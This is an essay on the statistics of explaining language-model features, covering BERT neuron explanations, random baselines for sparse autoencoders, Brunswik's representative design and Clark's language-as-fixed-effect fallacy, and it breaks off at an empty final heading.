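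The annotators varied a lot in how many patterns they found. Four of the six found between 0.8 and 1.6 per direction, while the other two found 0.56 and 0.58. (A rate above 1 is possible because one set can contain several patterns.) They read different sets, so differences between the sentences may explain some of this variation. The random sets give a direct estimate of how often people find patterns in sentences chosen at random. Annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 individual readings of these sets, or about a third. Requiring two people to find a pattern, a check that someone looking up a feature alone doesn't have, cut this to 14%.

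### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The illusion doesn't mean that BERT's directions are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence and moving in that direction, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one corpus lies. Mathematics might become more common along it in Quora questions and not in novels.
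- A **local concept** is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics are near each other, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

Explaining a neuron without qualification implies that it encodes a global concept, one that holds across datasets. Top examples from one corpus can't establish this, because a neuron that encodes only a dataset-level or local concept can also have ten top sentences about mathematics.

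To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the whole range of activations. They paired each of 915 tokens that were reasonably common in all four corpora with each of the 768 neurons, for a total of 702,720 pairs. For every pair, they sorted a corpus by the neuron's activation, split it into fifths, and counted the token's occurrences in each fifth. A pair is monotonic if the count rises at every step or falls at every step. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rises.

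Five counts can come in 5! = 120 orders. One order is rising and one is falling, so if every order is equally likely, the chance of a monotonic result is 2/120, or 1 in 60. The chance that $k$ independent corpora all give monotonic results is $(1/60)^k$, or $2/120^k$ if the trends must also go in the same direction.

| Corpora | Monotonic in each | Chance | Same direction in each | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
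| One | 23–30% | 1 in 60 | 23–30% | 1 in 60 |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 1 in 3,600 | 5.9–10.7% | 1 in 7,200 |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 1 in 216,000 | 2.4–3.7% | 1 in 864,000 |
| All four | 1.9% | 1 in 13 million | 1.6% | 1 in 104 million |

Bolukbasi and colleagues give the chance rate for only one corpus, 1.7%. The right comparison for the 1.9% in the last row is the chance rate for all four corpora, which is 1 in 13 million. Comparing it with 1.7% would wrongly suggest that nothing holds across all four. Chance would produce less than one such pair among the 702,720, and there were about 13,000.

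This calculation assumes that trends in different corpora are independent, which they might not be. Some tokens may tend to be monotonic everywhere, but rise in one corpus and fall in another. Comparing the directions tests this. If they were unrelated, a pair that is monotonic in all four corpora would have the same direction in all of them one time in eight. The actual share is about 84% (1.6 out of 1.9). The directions match in 98% of cases for the two Wikipedia corpora, which suggests that these are close to being two samples from one population. For every other pairing of corpora, they match in 80% to 87% of cases.

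BERT does have some global directions, but only 6% to 8% of the trends in a given corpus are monotonic in all four corpora. The strength of a neuron's relation to a word evidently depends on the corpus, which a statistical model can represent with random slopes. The trends that hold in all four are mostly uninteresting. The tokens involved most often are the quotation mark, with 125 neurons, and words such as "can", "is" and "was", though "god" is also common, with 76. The 13,000 pairs also don't represent 13,000 separate concepts, since a neuron that followed sentence length, for instance, would produce trends in many common words at once.

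Annotators named other kinds of things, including military conflict, census data, school districts and flirtation. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest two reasons why top examples might hide a real global concept. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ones may share a concept other than the one the neuron encodes. And if a direction mixes ten concepts, its top ten examples could include one sentence for each and appear to have no pattern.

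### One layer of an old model

It's unclear how much of this carries over to current practice. The annotated neurons all came from the last layer of one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and saw signs of the illusion there too, but they left a full analysis to others.

Using one number per sentence probably made the problem worse. It hides which word a neuron is responding to, so annotators have to guess from everything the sentences have in common. Today's pipelines highlight tokens, which leaves fewer possibilities.

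SAE features are also active less often than BERT's neurons, which should help. A BERT neuron assigns a value to every sentence, usually between −1 and 1, so every corpus has a top ten even if the neuron hardly responds to anything in it. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so if a corpus lacks whatever activates it, the researcher will find few or no activating examples. That is a clearer warning than ten sentences with a misleading pattern. But a feature that responds to different things in two corpora gives no such warning and can still mislead, and van der Ben and colleagues found that SAE explanations and their scores change with the corpus and the sample drawn from it.

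Another study suggests that BERT's neurons are poor units to explain. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used optimization to find the artificial input that most activated each of 924 neurons, drawn from all twelve layers. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while each neuron's most activating real word produced an average of 1.3, about 3% as much. The artificial inputs also didn't resemble words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, on a scale where "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". Baeumel and colleagues had to optimize for 250 to 450 neurons together before the results came close to words.

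They take the 3% as a sign that real words capture little of what a neuron encodes. Whether that follows depends on which inputs the explanation is meant to cover. The artificial inputs lie in a part of BERT's input space that no word occupies, so they are weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on text. The need for hundreds of neurons is better evidence against explaining neurons one at a time.

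### Random baselines for SAEs

If the problem is that neurons are the wrong directions, learning better directions might fix it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) partly supports this. Individual neurons in the residual stream (the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to) were no more interpretable than random directions, much as in BERT, but sparse autoencoder features were more interpretable than both.

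Later tests used harder baselines. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on these randomized models in the usual way. An open model wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE, and they scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

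The scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped for the largest model, but the randomized versions did worse for the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word had a different input each time. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

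A random network can pass because it treats each token consistently. The word "coffee" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers don't fully scramble it, so an SAE can learn a feature that activates on "coffee". Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. The entropy is 0 if all the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things, but it stayed low in the randomized models.

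This problem differs from the one with neuron 221. "Activates on the word coffee" may accurately describe a feature in a random network, and may hold in every corpus, without being evidence that the network learned anything. Testing an explanation on more text can reveal that it doesn't generalize, but not whether the feature came from training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder, which determines when each feature activates. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction). They trained the rest of each SAE on 500 million tokens.

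For 200 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from up to 15 top examples. It then classified 100 passages, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths. A fully trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.90 on average, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

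The conclusion is fair for the decoder. But an explanation and its score depend only on when a feature activates, which the soft-frozen SAE's unconstrained encoder could learn from data. The frozen encoder is the closest match to BERT's random directions, because each feature is then a random mix of neurons with a learned threshold. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so on this test learned features were much easier to explain than random ones. The two results are compatible, since Bolukbasi and colleagues checked only whether ten top examples had something in common. The later test also measured whether the explanation could be used to distinguish activating passages, including those with weaker activations, from others.

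Korznikov and colleagues also compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on two other tests, finding a feature that picks out a given concept and editing one fact without changing others. They trained three copies of each SAE, and the fully trained ones were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons, so "match" overstates how well the baselines did on these tests. The interpretability scores come from a single run and were not tested for significance in this way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which repeated common SAE evaluations with different random seeds, puts the smallest reliable difference for automated interpretability well below 0.04. A gap of 0.02 could therefore be real or noise. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations and "not a verdict against SAEs".

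Some tests clearly separate learned features from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study of SAEs for a model trained on chess games, where researchers know the exact position on the board. SAEs for the trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from features, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialized model. But pieces that haven't moved can inflate the score. In an early layer that held little information about the board, the SAEs scored 0.52, which dropped to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares.

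Researchers can examine how a feature affects the model's output, even though language has no equivalent of the chessboard to check against. Paulo and colleagues built an SAE with 131,072 random directions and changed its features inside the model. The effects on the output were uninterpretable, even in late layers, where features of ordinary SAEs tend to have effects that are easier to explain. A reader could not learn this from a random direction's top examples alone.

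## Brunswik's case for sampling stimuli as well as subjects

Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to detect questions about songs until Bolukbasi and colleagues tested it on other kinds of text. Egon Brunswik had described a similar problem in psychology decades earlier. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he complained that experimenters chose their subjects carefully but not their stimuli. They would generalize to all situations from two pictures, though they wouldn't generalize to all adults from two people.

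Brunswik called it a double standard to sample many subjects but few stimuli. Many of his examples are studies of whether people can judge intelligence or personality from appearance. In one, 63 judges rated 12 photographs. In another, 274 judges rated 12 children, and in a third, 323 judges watched films of 15 students. One psychologist took a newspaper story as proof that such judgments are futile in general. In the story, a crowd couldn't tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage.

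Adding more judges doesn't make up for having too few faces to judge. If appearance were unrelated to intelligence, the correlation between 15 students' average ratings and their actual intelligence would still range from about −0.5 to 0.5 in 95% of samples, whether 30 people rated them or 30,000. Brunswik therefore separated populational generality (whether other people would respond the same way) from ecological generality (whether the same people would respond the same way to other situations). He suspected that the second needs more attention, because people are probably more alike than situations are.

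The habit lasted. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, checked 43 textbooks on research methods. Almost all of them stressed representative samples of participants, and seven mentioned representative samples of stimuli. (Psychologists don't really meet the first standard either, since they rarely draw participants at random and often just test students.)

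### Systematic and representative design

Brunswik called the usual method in experimental psychology "systematic design". The experimenter changes one or a few variables in planned steps and holds everything else constant or lets it vary at random. This is a good way to find causes, but Brunswik objected to both of its main forms.

In the simple form, only one variable is supposed to change, but others change with it. If people judge the lengths of bars at a fixed distance, a longer bar also casts a longer image on the retina, so the results can't show which length they are judging. A factorial design solves this by combining every level of one variable with every level of the other. But it also removes the correlations between the variables in ordinary life and can produce combinations that never occur there.

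Results from such experiments may not carry over to the situations people care about. During the Second World War, the medical examination of American recruits included a laboratory test of depth perception in which people line up rods at equal distances from themselves. The test removes nearly every cue to distance except the difference between the two eyes' views. According to Brunswik, scores on the test had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers did at tasks such as landing a plane, where quite different cues are available.

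Brunswik's alternative, representative design, is to sample situations from the environment to which the results should apply. He called this environment the ecology, meaning the natural surroundings of a person or species, including how often things occur there and which occur together. Random sampling is the best way to choose the situations. An experimenter can also pick a variety of cases more informally, which Brunswik called canvassing, or use every case if there are few enough. The experimenter then uses statistics to separate the causes, instead of controlling the stimuli beforehand.

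Brunswik accepted that systematic experiments can prove that something is possible "at least under certain conditions", which is often all a researcher wants. He thought they were weakest at estimating how much each of several competing factors matters, because the estimate depends on the range and frequency of values the experimenter happened to choose.

### One student's estimates of size

Brunswik tried out his method in a study he published in 1944. For four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine on and around the Berkeley campus, stopping her at random intervals to have her estimate the size of whatever was most conspicuous to her at that moment. The student also estimated the object's distance and how large it would be in a picture of the scene. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, describe a typical exchange,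 in which she picks out a second-floor window and estimates its size as three and a half feet. The experimenter made independent estimates and then took measurements.

This produced 174 situations. Brunswik analyzed the 93 in which the object was at right angles to her line of sight, so that slant wouldn't distort it. On a logarithmic scale, her estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the real sizes. She was considerably worse at judging the size of the image on her retina, even when she tried to. People evidently judge the sizes of objects much better than the sizes of the retinal images they must work from.

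The correlation of 0.99 makes her estimates seem more accurate than they were. The largest thing she judged was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and with a range that wide, the correlation can stay close to 1 even if some estimates are wrong by a factor of three or four, as a few of hers were. But the range is part of the result, because it came from her surroundings rather than from an experimenter's choice of stimuli.

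Brunswik used the same data to check two old laboratory findings. The data supported Weber's law, which says that errors grow in proportion to the size of the thing judged. They did not show the vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a horizontal one of the same length. If anything, the trend ran slightly the other way, though this is weak evidence because the sample had only 25 vertical and 57 horizontal lengths. Experimenters had mostly demonstrated the illusion with a few line drawings, such as an L or a T.

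The study had only one subject, or two counting the experimenter, whose estimates were about as accurate as the subject's. Dhami and colleagues note that Brunswik conceded he had never precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling.

### What "ecological validity" meant

Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue and the property of the environment that it indicates. His book reports preliminary figures from Stanford Seidner, who took random points in magazine photographs and worked out how far away the objects there were. Height in the picture correlated with distance at about 0.6, and brightness at only about 0.2. The number of things between two objects correlated at about 0.4 with the difference in their distances. These figures are rough, since each comes from just 75 instances in 12 pictures.

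Seidner got these numbers from photographs, without needing an observer, so they don't measure how heavily people rely on each cue. People may ignore a valid cue or rely heavily on one that is nearly worthless, as Brunswik thought they did with many social stereotypes.

Today most people use "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles real life. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a commentary on an article that called for more natural stimuli, argues that this popular concept is ill-formed and lacks specificity. It also differs from Brunswik's concept. If a designer placed the objects in a virtual room so that height in the picture had no relation to distance, the room could still look entirely lifelike, but height would have no ecological validity in Brunswik's sense as a cue to distance.

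### Where sampling changed the results

Brunswik had a theoretical argument for representative design but no experiments that compared it with systematic design. Those comparisons came later, and the clearest are about overconfidence. In a typical study, people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore?" and say how sure they are. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right only about 80% of the time. Psychologists took this as evidence of a basic flaw in human reasoning.

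In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggested that people might look overconfident in experiments because of how the questions were chosen. Asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger, someone who knows that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports, and that cities with such airports tend to be larger, will reasonably choose Atlanta, but Baltimore was larger at the time. If experimenters favor questions with surprising answers, good cues will fail more often in the experiment than outside it, and people who trust those cues will look overconfident. On a hand-picked set of questions, people's average confidence was 66.7%, but they got only 52.9% right. The overconfidence disappeared on questions about randomly drawn German cities, where average confidence was 70.8% and people got 71.7% right.

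Hoffrage co-wrote both that study and the 2004 review, but Peter Juslin's group independently predicted and found the same thing. Juslin and two colleagues later went through 130 data sets. Hoffrage and Hertwig report that overconfidence averaged 9 percentage points in the 95 sets with selected questions and 1 point in the 35 with representative ones. The difference remained when Juslin's group controlled for difficulty. Critics had pointed out that selected questions also tend to be harder, and that hard questions produce overconfidence however the experimenter chose them.

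Anders Winman found similar results in an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the fact that one would have known the answer. On selected questions, 14 of 20 people were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight, compared with 3 of 20 on representative questions.

Other research gave less consistent results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences and three didn't. In one of the six, seven livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven characteristics when they rated 64 written descriptions of pigs, but fewer than three when they rated photographs of eight pigs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted a characteristic as used only if its effect was statistically significant, and with only eight pigs very few effects could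 be. In another study, students weighted two features of cars differently in the two conditions, but both sets of weights predicted their later ratings equally well.

In visual perception, James Cutting and colleagues found little or no difference between results from representative and selected stimuli. Dhami and colleagues suggest that perception may depend less on the choice of stimuli than reasoning does. Representative sampling therefore doesn't always change the results, and it changed them most where experimenters had a reason to pick misleading items.

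### When one stimulus represents a whole category

A poor choice of stimuli can also mean that an experiment doesn't measure what the experimenter thinks it does. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl imagine a researcher who tests whether people with longer first names seem more intelligent by comparing ratings of the same essay when it is attributed to "Fred" and to "Mirajoul". Any difference could be due to the length of the names, the ethnicity they suggest, or something else about them. Wells and Windschitl call this a threat to construct validity, since the experimenter can't tell which property caused the effect, even after testing thousands of people.

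Psychologists regularly published studies in which one man represented men and one woman represented women. Research on child witnesses shows the consequences. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found that they believed them more, and some found no difference. Most had used a single child and a single adult, so they had compared two particular people rather than two age groups. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults giving testimony, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied much more within each age group than between the groups, and a random eight-year-old had a roughly even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult.

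Picking a typical example doesn't reliably solve this, because examples that seem typical often aren't. Someone comparing the effects of rock and classical music on learning might choose the Rolling Stones and Beethoven, but Wells and Windschitl point out that both are probably closer to the ideal of their category than to its average.

The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, because the original result might come from peculiarities of the original stimuli.

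### Objections to representative design

An experimenter who samples from a population has to define it, and there is often no single right definition. Hoffrage and Hertwig, who favor representative design, give an awkward example from their own field. Austrian students compared the sizes of randomly drawn American cities. When the cities came from all those with more than 200,000 inhabitants, the students were underconfident by 1.6 points. Other students, whose cities came from those with more than 400,000 inhabitants, were overconfident by 12.1 points, nearly as much as people had been on the hand-picked questions in 1991. Each group had only ten students, but 40 more, for whom the researchers controlled how the cities were paired, showed a similar gap.

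The cause seems to be that cues work differently in the two populations. Having heard of a city was a better guide to its size in the larger set (right 77% of the time) than in the smaller one (69%). Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they have no general solution. They suggest using small populations with clear boundaries (all African states, for instance), building artificial worlds where the experimenter controls everything participants encounter, measuring how often people actually meet different items, or sampling from a person's day as Brunswik did. Researchers must still choose a population, but naming it at least lets readers see what the result depends on.

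A second difficulty is that possible causes are often correlated in natural samples, which makes their effects hard to separate. Rieskamp and Hoffrage tested which of eight strategies people use to guess which of four companies made the most profit. With randomly drawn companies, any two strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time on average, and each strategy correctly predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices. The researchers then selected companies on which the strategies disagreed. The strategies now predicted between 33% and 66% of choices, and it was much easier to tell which one each person was using. But the selected companies alone would have made all the strategies look worse than they are in ordinary use. This example supports Dhami and colleagues' conclusion that the two designs serve different purposes.

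Random sampling can also yield too few rare cases to study. Sometimes the members of a group each hold different pieces of information, and nobody can see the best option without combining them. Such cases are useful for testing how groups share information, but in one simulation only 456 of 300,000 random scenarios were of this kind. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two. Researchers who want to study these cases therefore have to select them deliberately, and the results can't then be presented as typical of group decisions.

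Finally, representative design is a lot of work. Brunswik wrote that the size study took an "almost inordinate amount of working time". Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies by researchers who explicitly endorsed his ideas, and 42 of them used made-up cases. Of those 42, 33 built the cases with a factorial design, and none of the 33 removed unrealistic combinations. Small effects also require many stimuli. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects took more than 100 stimuli, and it proposes planning for each participant to see only some of them.

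### Choosing stimuli deliberately

Some psychologists now argue that representativeness is the wrong goal for most experiments. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, says that researchers should choose stimuli so that any effect occurs for the hypothesized reason, and worry less about whether those stimuli resemble the ones they left out. On this view, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough, and how researchers choose stimuli matters more than how many they use.

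*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), which Simonsohn wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, calls the usual way of choosing stimuli "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible". It proposes Mix-and-Match, in which researchers divide the possible stimuli into groups and sample from each by a method that others can repeat. They also fill in a form for readers describing how they chose the stimuli.

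The other half of the proposal is to report results for each stimulus. A stimulus plot shows each stimulus's effect next to the spread that chance alone would produce if all the true effects were equal. Simonsohn applied it to a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. Averaged over 20 pairs of stories, they clearly did. But nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect, and the largest effect came from a pair in which a man cut himself either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. People might reveal that secret to get him help, a motive unrelated to the hypothesis.

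An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In another study, a confident pose seemed to make no difference to how often participants chose Black partners for a task (23% versus 22%). The plot shows that one man's share fell from 47% to 13% when he posed confidently, and that about half of the individual effects were statistically significant, some positive and some negative.

Researchers who study spoken words often deliberately choose one group of words that is low on some property and another that is high, then match the groups on everything else they can think of. Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2018) found in *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom* that comparing such groups can lead to wrong conclusions. A written, repeatable selection procedure should reduce this risk, since it leaves researchers less room to try one selection after another.

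### A feature's ecology

Brunswik and the later psychologists were writing about people, so applying their arguments to features of a neural network is an inference. The feature corresponds to the student, and passages of text correspond to the situations in which the experimenter stopped her. Studying a single feature is not a problem, because the relevant sample is the set of passages used to explain it. Explaining other features does not enlarge that sample. The 300,000 neurons that Bills and colleagues explained are useful for statements about neurons in general, but they add nothing to the five passages behind any one explanation, just as using 323 judges did not enlarge a sample of 15 students.

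In a systematic design the experimenter chooses the stimuli, and in a representative design the experimenter samples them from the environment. A list of top examples fits neither design, because the researcher selects the examples by the response, which makes them closer to an ideal than to an average. If Brunswik had kept only the ten situations in which the student gave her largest estimates, his record would probably have consisted of buildings and stretches of landscape, with no cups or pencils. It would have described quite well what she saw as enormous, but it would have been useless for checking Weber's law.

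A corpus is the obvious candidate for a language model's ecology. Psychologists have used text in this way for people: Anderson and Schooler took newspaper headlines, recorded speech to children and three years of Anderson's email as records of the demands that the environment makes on memory. A corpus suits a language model even better, since text is all it encounters. Brunswik noted that physical sizes have a natural range and distribution only when limited to those a person attends to. Passages in a corpus likewise have frequencies, unlike the set of all possible strings. Choosing a corpus raises the reference-class problem again, and the example of the Austrian students suggests that even a modest change in the population's boundary can matter.

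Ecological validity in Brunswik's sense may explain part of why labels change between corpora. For example, a feature might respond to a chatty tone. In a corpus of 1,000 passages, 100 are chatty, and 80 of those contain an idiom, as do 45 of the other 900. A chatty tone then has a correlation of 0.68 with idioms, and the explanation "activates on idioms" is right for 80% of the passages that activate the feature. In a second corpus, only 10 of the 100 chatty passages contain an idiom, and the rest is the same. The correlation drops to 0.07 and the explanation is right for only 10% of the activating passages, although the feature hasn't changed. A researcher who suspected this could measure both correlations without running the model. The second corpus would also be better for finding out what the feature responds to, because 90 of its 100 chatty passages have no idiom.

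## The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language usually test a few dozen people on a list of words, hoping the results will hold for other people and other words. For a long time, their statistics justified generalizing only to other people. E. B. Coleman pointed this out in 1964, and Herbert Clark named the mistake "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Brunswik had described the same double standard, but Clark also showed how to calculate its effect on a result. According to a retrospective in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing* (volume 27), Clark estimated that "almost everyone" in language research had made the mistake.

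### Two experimenters, two word lists

Clark illustrated the fallacy with a thought experiment of Coleman's, which Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?* Suppose people are equally good with nouns and verbs at some task, such as reading words aloud. One experimenter thinks nouns are easier, picks nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Another thinks verbs are easier, picks different words at random, and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

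Neither experimenter made an arithmetical error, and both results would probably replicate with new people and the same words. But one list happened to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs. The experimenters compared the difference between nouns and verbs with the variation between people, which can only show whether other people would respond the same way to those words.

This would happen often. Suppose each experimenter uses ten nouns and ten verbs, and luck in choosing them makes the difference between the two lists vary with a standard deviation of about 14 milliseconds. With 20 subjects, differences between people add a standard error of 10 milliseconds, which shrinks as the number of subjects grows. If nouns and verbs are really equal, a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. A test that ignores the variation between words does much worse:

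| Subjects | Error from people (ms) | Error from words (ms) | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 14 | 24% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 14 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 14 | 89% |

Testing more people makes the problem worse, because the experimenter then detects the accidental difference between the lists more reliably. With 200 subjects each, the two experimenters have a 22% chance of getting significant results in opposite directions.

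Under one of several definitions statisticians use, a factor is fixed if the tested levels are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand for a larger population. Word type is fixed here, since nouns and verbs are the two types the experimenters want to compare. Subjects and words are random, because the experimenters want to make claims about people and words they didn't test. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed in the calculation and then draw a conclusion that covers untested words.

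Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether drivers can read the 20 words on a certain set of road signs can treat those words as fixed, because the question is only about them.

### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's correction combines two analyses of the same data. Suppose 20 subjects each read 10 nouns and 10 verbs, and read the nouns 30 milliseconds faster. An F ratio compares an effect with the variation one would expect without it. With only two word types, the ratio is the difference divided by its standard error, squared.

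In the analysis by subjects, the researcher averages each person's times for the nouns and for the verbs, which leaves 20 differences, one per person. If the standard error of their mean is 10 milliseconds, then

$$F_1 = \frac{30^2}{10^2} = 9$$

with 1 and 19 degrees of freedom. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 4.38, so the result passes easily.

In the analysis by items, the researcher averages each word's times over all the people and compares the ten noun averages with the ten verb averages. If the squared standard error is 200 (an error of about 14 milliseconds), then

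$$F_2 = \frac{30^2}{200} = 4.5$$

with 1 and 18 degrees of freedom. The threshold is 4.41, so this passes too, though only just.

A researcher might think that F1 has established the result for other people and F2 for other words, and therefore that it holds for both. But averaging over the words hides the variation between words, and averaging over the people hides the variation between people. Someone who repeated the study with new people and new words would face both kinds of error at once. Adding the squared errors gives 100 + 200 = 300, and 900/300 is only 3.0. Clark's formula gives the same value directly from the two F ratios:

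$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2} = \frac{9 \times 4.5}{9 + 4.5} = 3.0$$

The first number of degrees of freedom is still 1. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the second number in each of the two analyses (19 and 18), the new second number is

$$\frac{(F_1 + F_2)^2}{F_1^2/n_2 + F_2^2/n_1} = \frac{13.5^2}{81/18 + 20.25/19} \approx 33$$

The threshold for 1 and 33 degrees of freedom is 4.14, so the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.09). The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of nouns would be 9 to 51 milliseconds if only the people were treated as a random sample, but it widens to −5 to 65 milliseconds when the words are treated as one too.

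If F1 and F2 are equal, min F′ is half of either, so two results that are each barely significant will always give a nonsignificant min F′. In slides on the method, Schuurman (2011) describes an effect in real data that was significant by subjects and marginally significant by items, but whose min F′ was not significant (p = 0.195).

The "min" is there because random noise in single responses contributes to both squared errors, so adding them counts the noise twice. This makes min F′ a lower bound on F′, a more exact ratio that takes more work to compute and needs the full data. In the simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976), min F′ was usually very close to F′. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone could produce false positives at least ten times as often as it should, or in at least half of all tests at the 5% level.

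Researchers adopted the two analyses but mostly left out the step that combines them. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, found that 120 of 124 relevant articles in five volumes of the *Journal of Memory and Language* reported only F1 and F2. Researchers usually accepted a result if both were significant, a rule that Clark had never recommended and that the case above shows to be wrong.

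### Should words count as random?

Edward Wike and James Church criticized the correction in 1976, and Clark, Jacob Cohen, Geoffrey Keppel and another statistician discussed their criticism in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). Much of the dispute, then and later, was about the fact that experimenters almost never draw words at random. They choose words of suitable length and familiarity, throw out odd ones, and adjust the lists until they look balanced.

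This objection is serious because the mathematics assumes random draws. *Against statistical significance* (Koplenig, 2019) explains the assumption with flowers picked at random in a rainforest. The picker could by chance collect too many red flowers with four petals, and statistical inference assigns a probability to such unlucky samples. If the picker chose the flowers by taste, that probability has no clear meaning.

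But experimenters don't draw their subjects at random either, and few people conclude that F1 is meaningless. Treating the words as fixed amounts to assuming that other words would give the same result, which is a much stronger assumption than that the chosen words resemble a random sample. If the words are a biased selection, the real uncertainty about other words is probably larger than min F′ allows for, and using F1 instead understates it further.

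Critics have a stronger objection when a study uses nearly all the words in a class. English has only a few personal pronouns, so a study that tests all of them has no others to generalize to. To account for this, the researcher multiplies the variance between words by $(Q-q)/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of words in the class and $q$ is the number the study uses. Suppose the two lists in the example came from classes of 12 words each, and all of the squared error from words came from real differences between words. Only 2/12 of that error would remain, or about 33 instead of 200. The F ratio would be 900/133, or 6.8, and the difference would be significant.

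The right test also depends on how the experimenter arranged the words. Many experiments can use the same words in both conditions. To test whether reading "doctor" helps people recognize "nurse", an experimenter can show "nurse" to half the subjects after "doctor" and to the other half after an unrelated word. An easy word then helps both conditions equally. Raaijmakers and colleagues argue that F1 is the correct test for such counterbalanced designs, and for lists in which the experimenter has carefully matched each word with a similar one. On their view, many of the item analyses researchers had been running were unnecessary.

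They are right that this removes accidental differences between the lists, but it doesn't remove differences in the effect itself. If "doctor" helps with "nurse" but most other pairs show no effect, the average will depend on which pairs the experimenter chose. Raaijmakers discussed this case in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003). In *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, on the blog Psychological Statistics, Baguley accepts the argument for matching only in part, because any rule that narrows the choice of words also narrows the population they represent. An experimenter who pairs each noun with a verb of the same length, sound and frequency has to leave out most nouns, and can't assume that the result applies to them.

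Matching is also harder to check than many researchers think. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, reviewed 86 articles in the journal *Brain & Language* that described known properties of their words or subjects. In 58 of them, the researchers ran significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of those, they took a nonsignificant result as evidence that the groups matched. But with ten words per list, a test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than 80% of the time.

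Sassenhagen and Alday's more basic complaint is that the researchers used the wrong population. To know whether word length could have distorted an experiment, a researcher needs the lengths of the words in that experiment, not an inference about all nouns and verbs. The word lists are the whole population for this check, even though they are a sample when the researcher makes a claim about nouns in general.

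### What the correction costs

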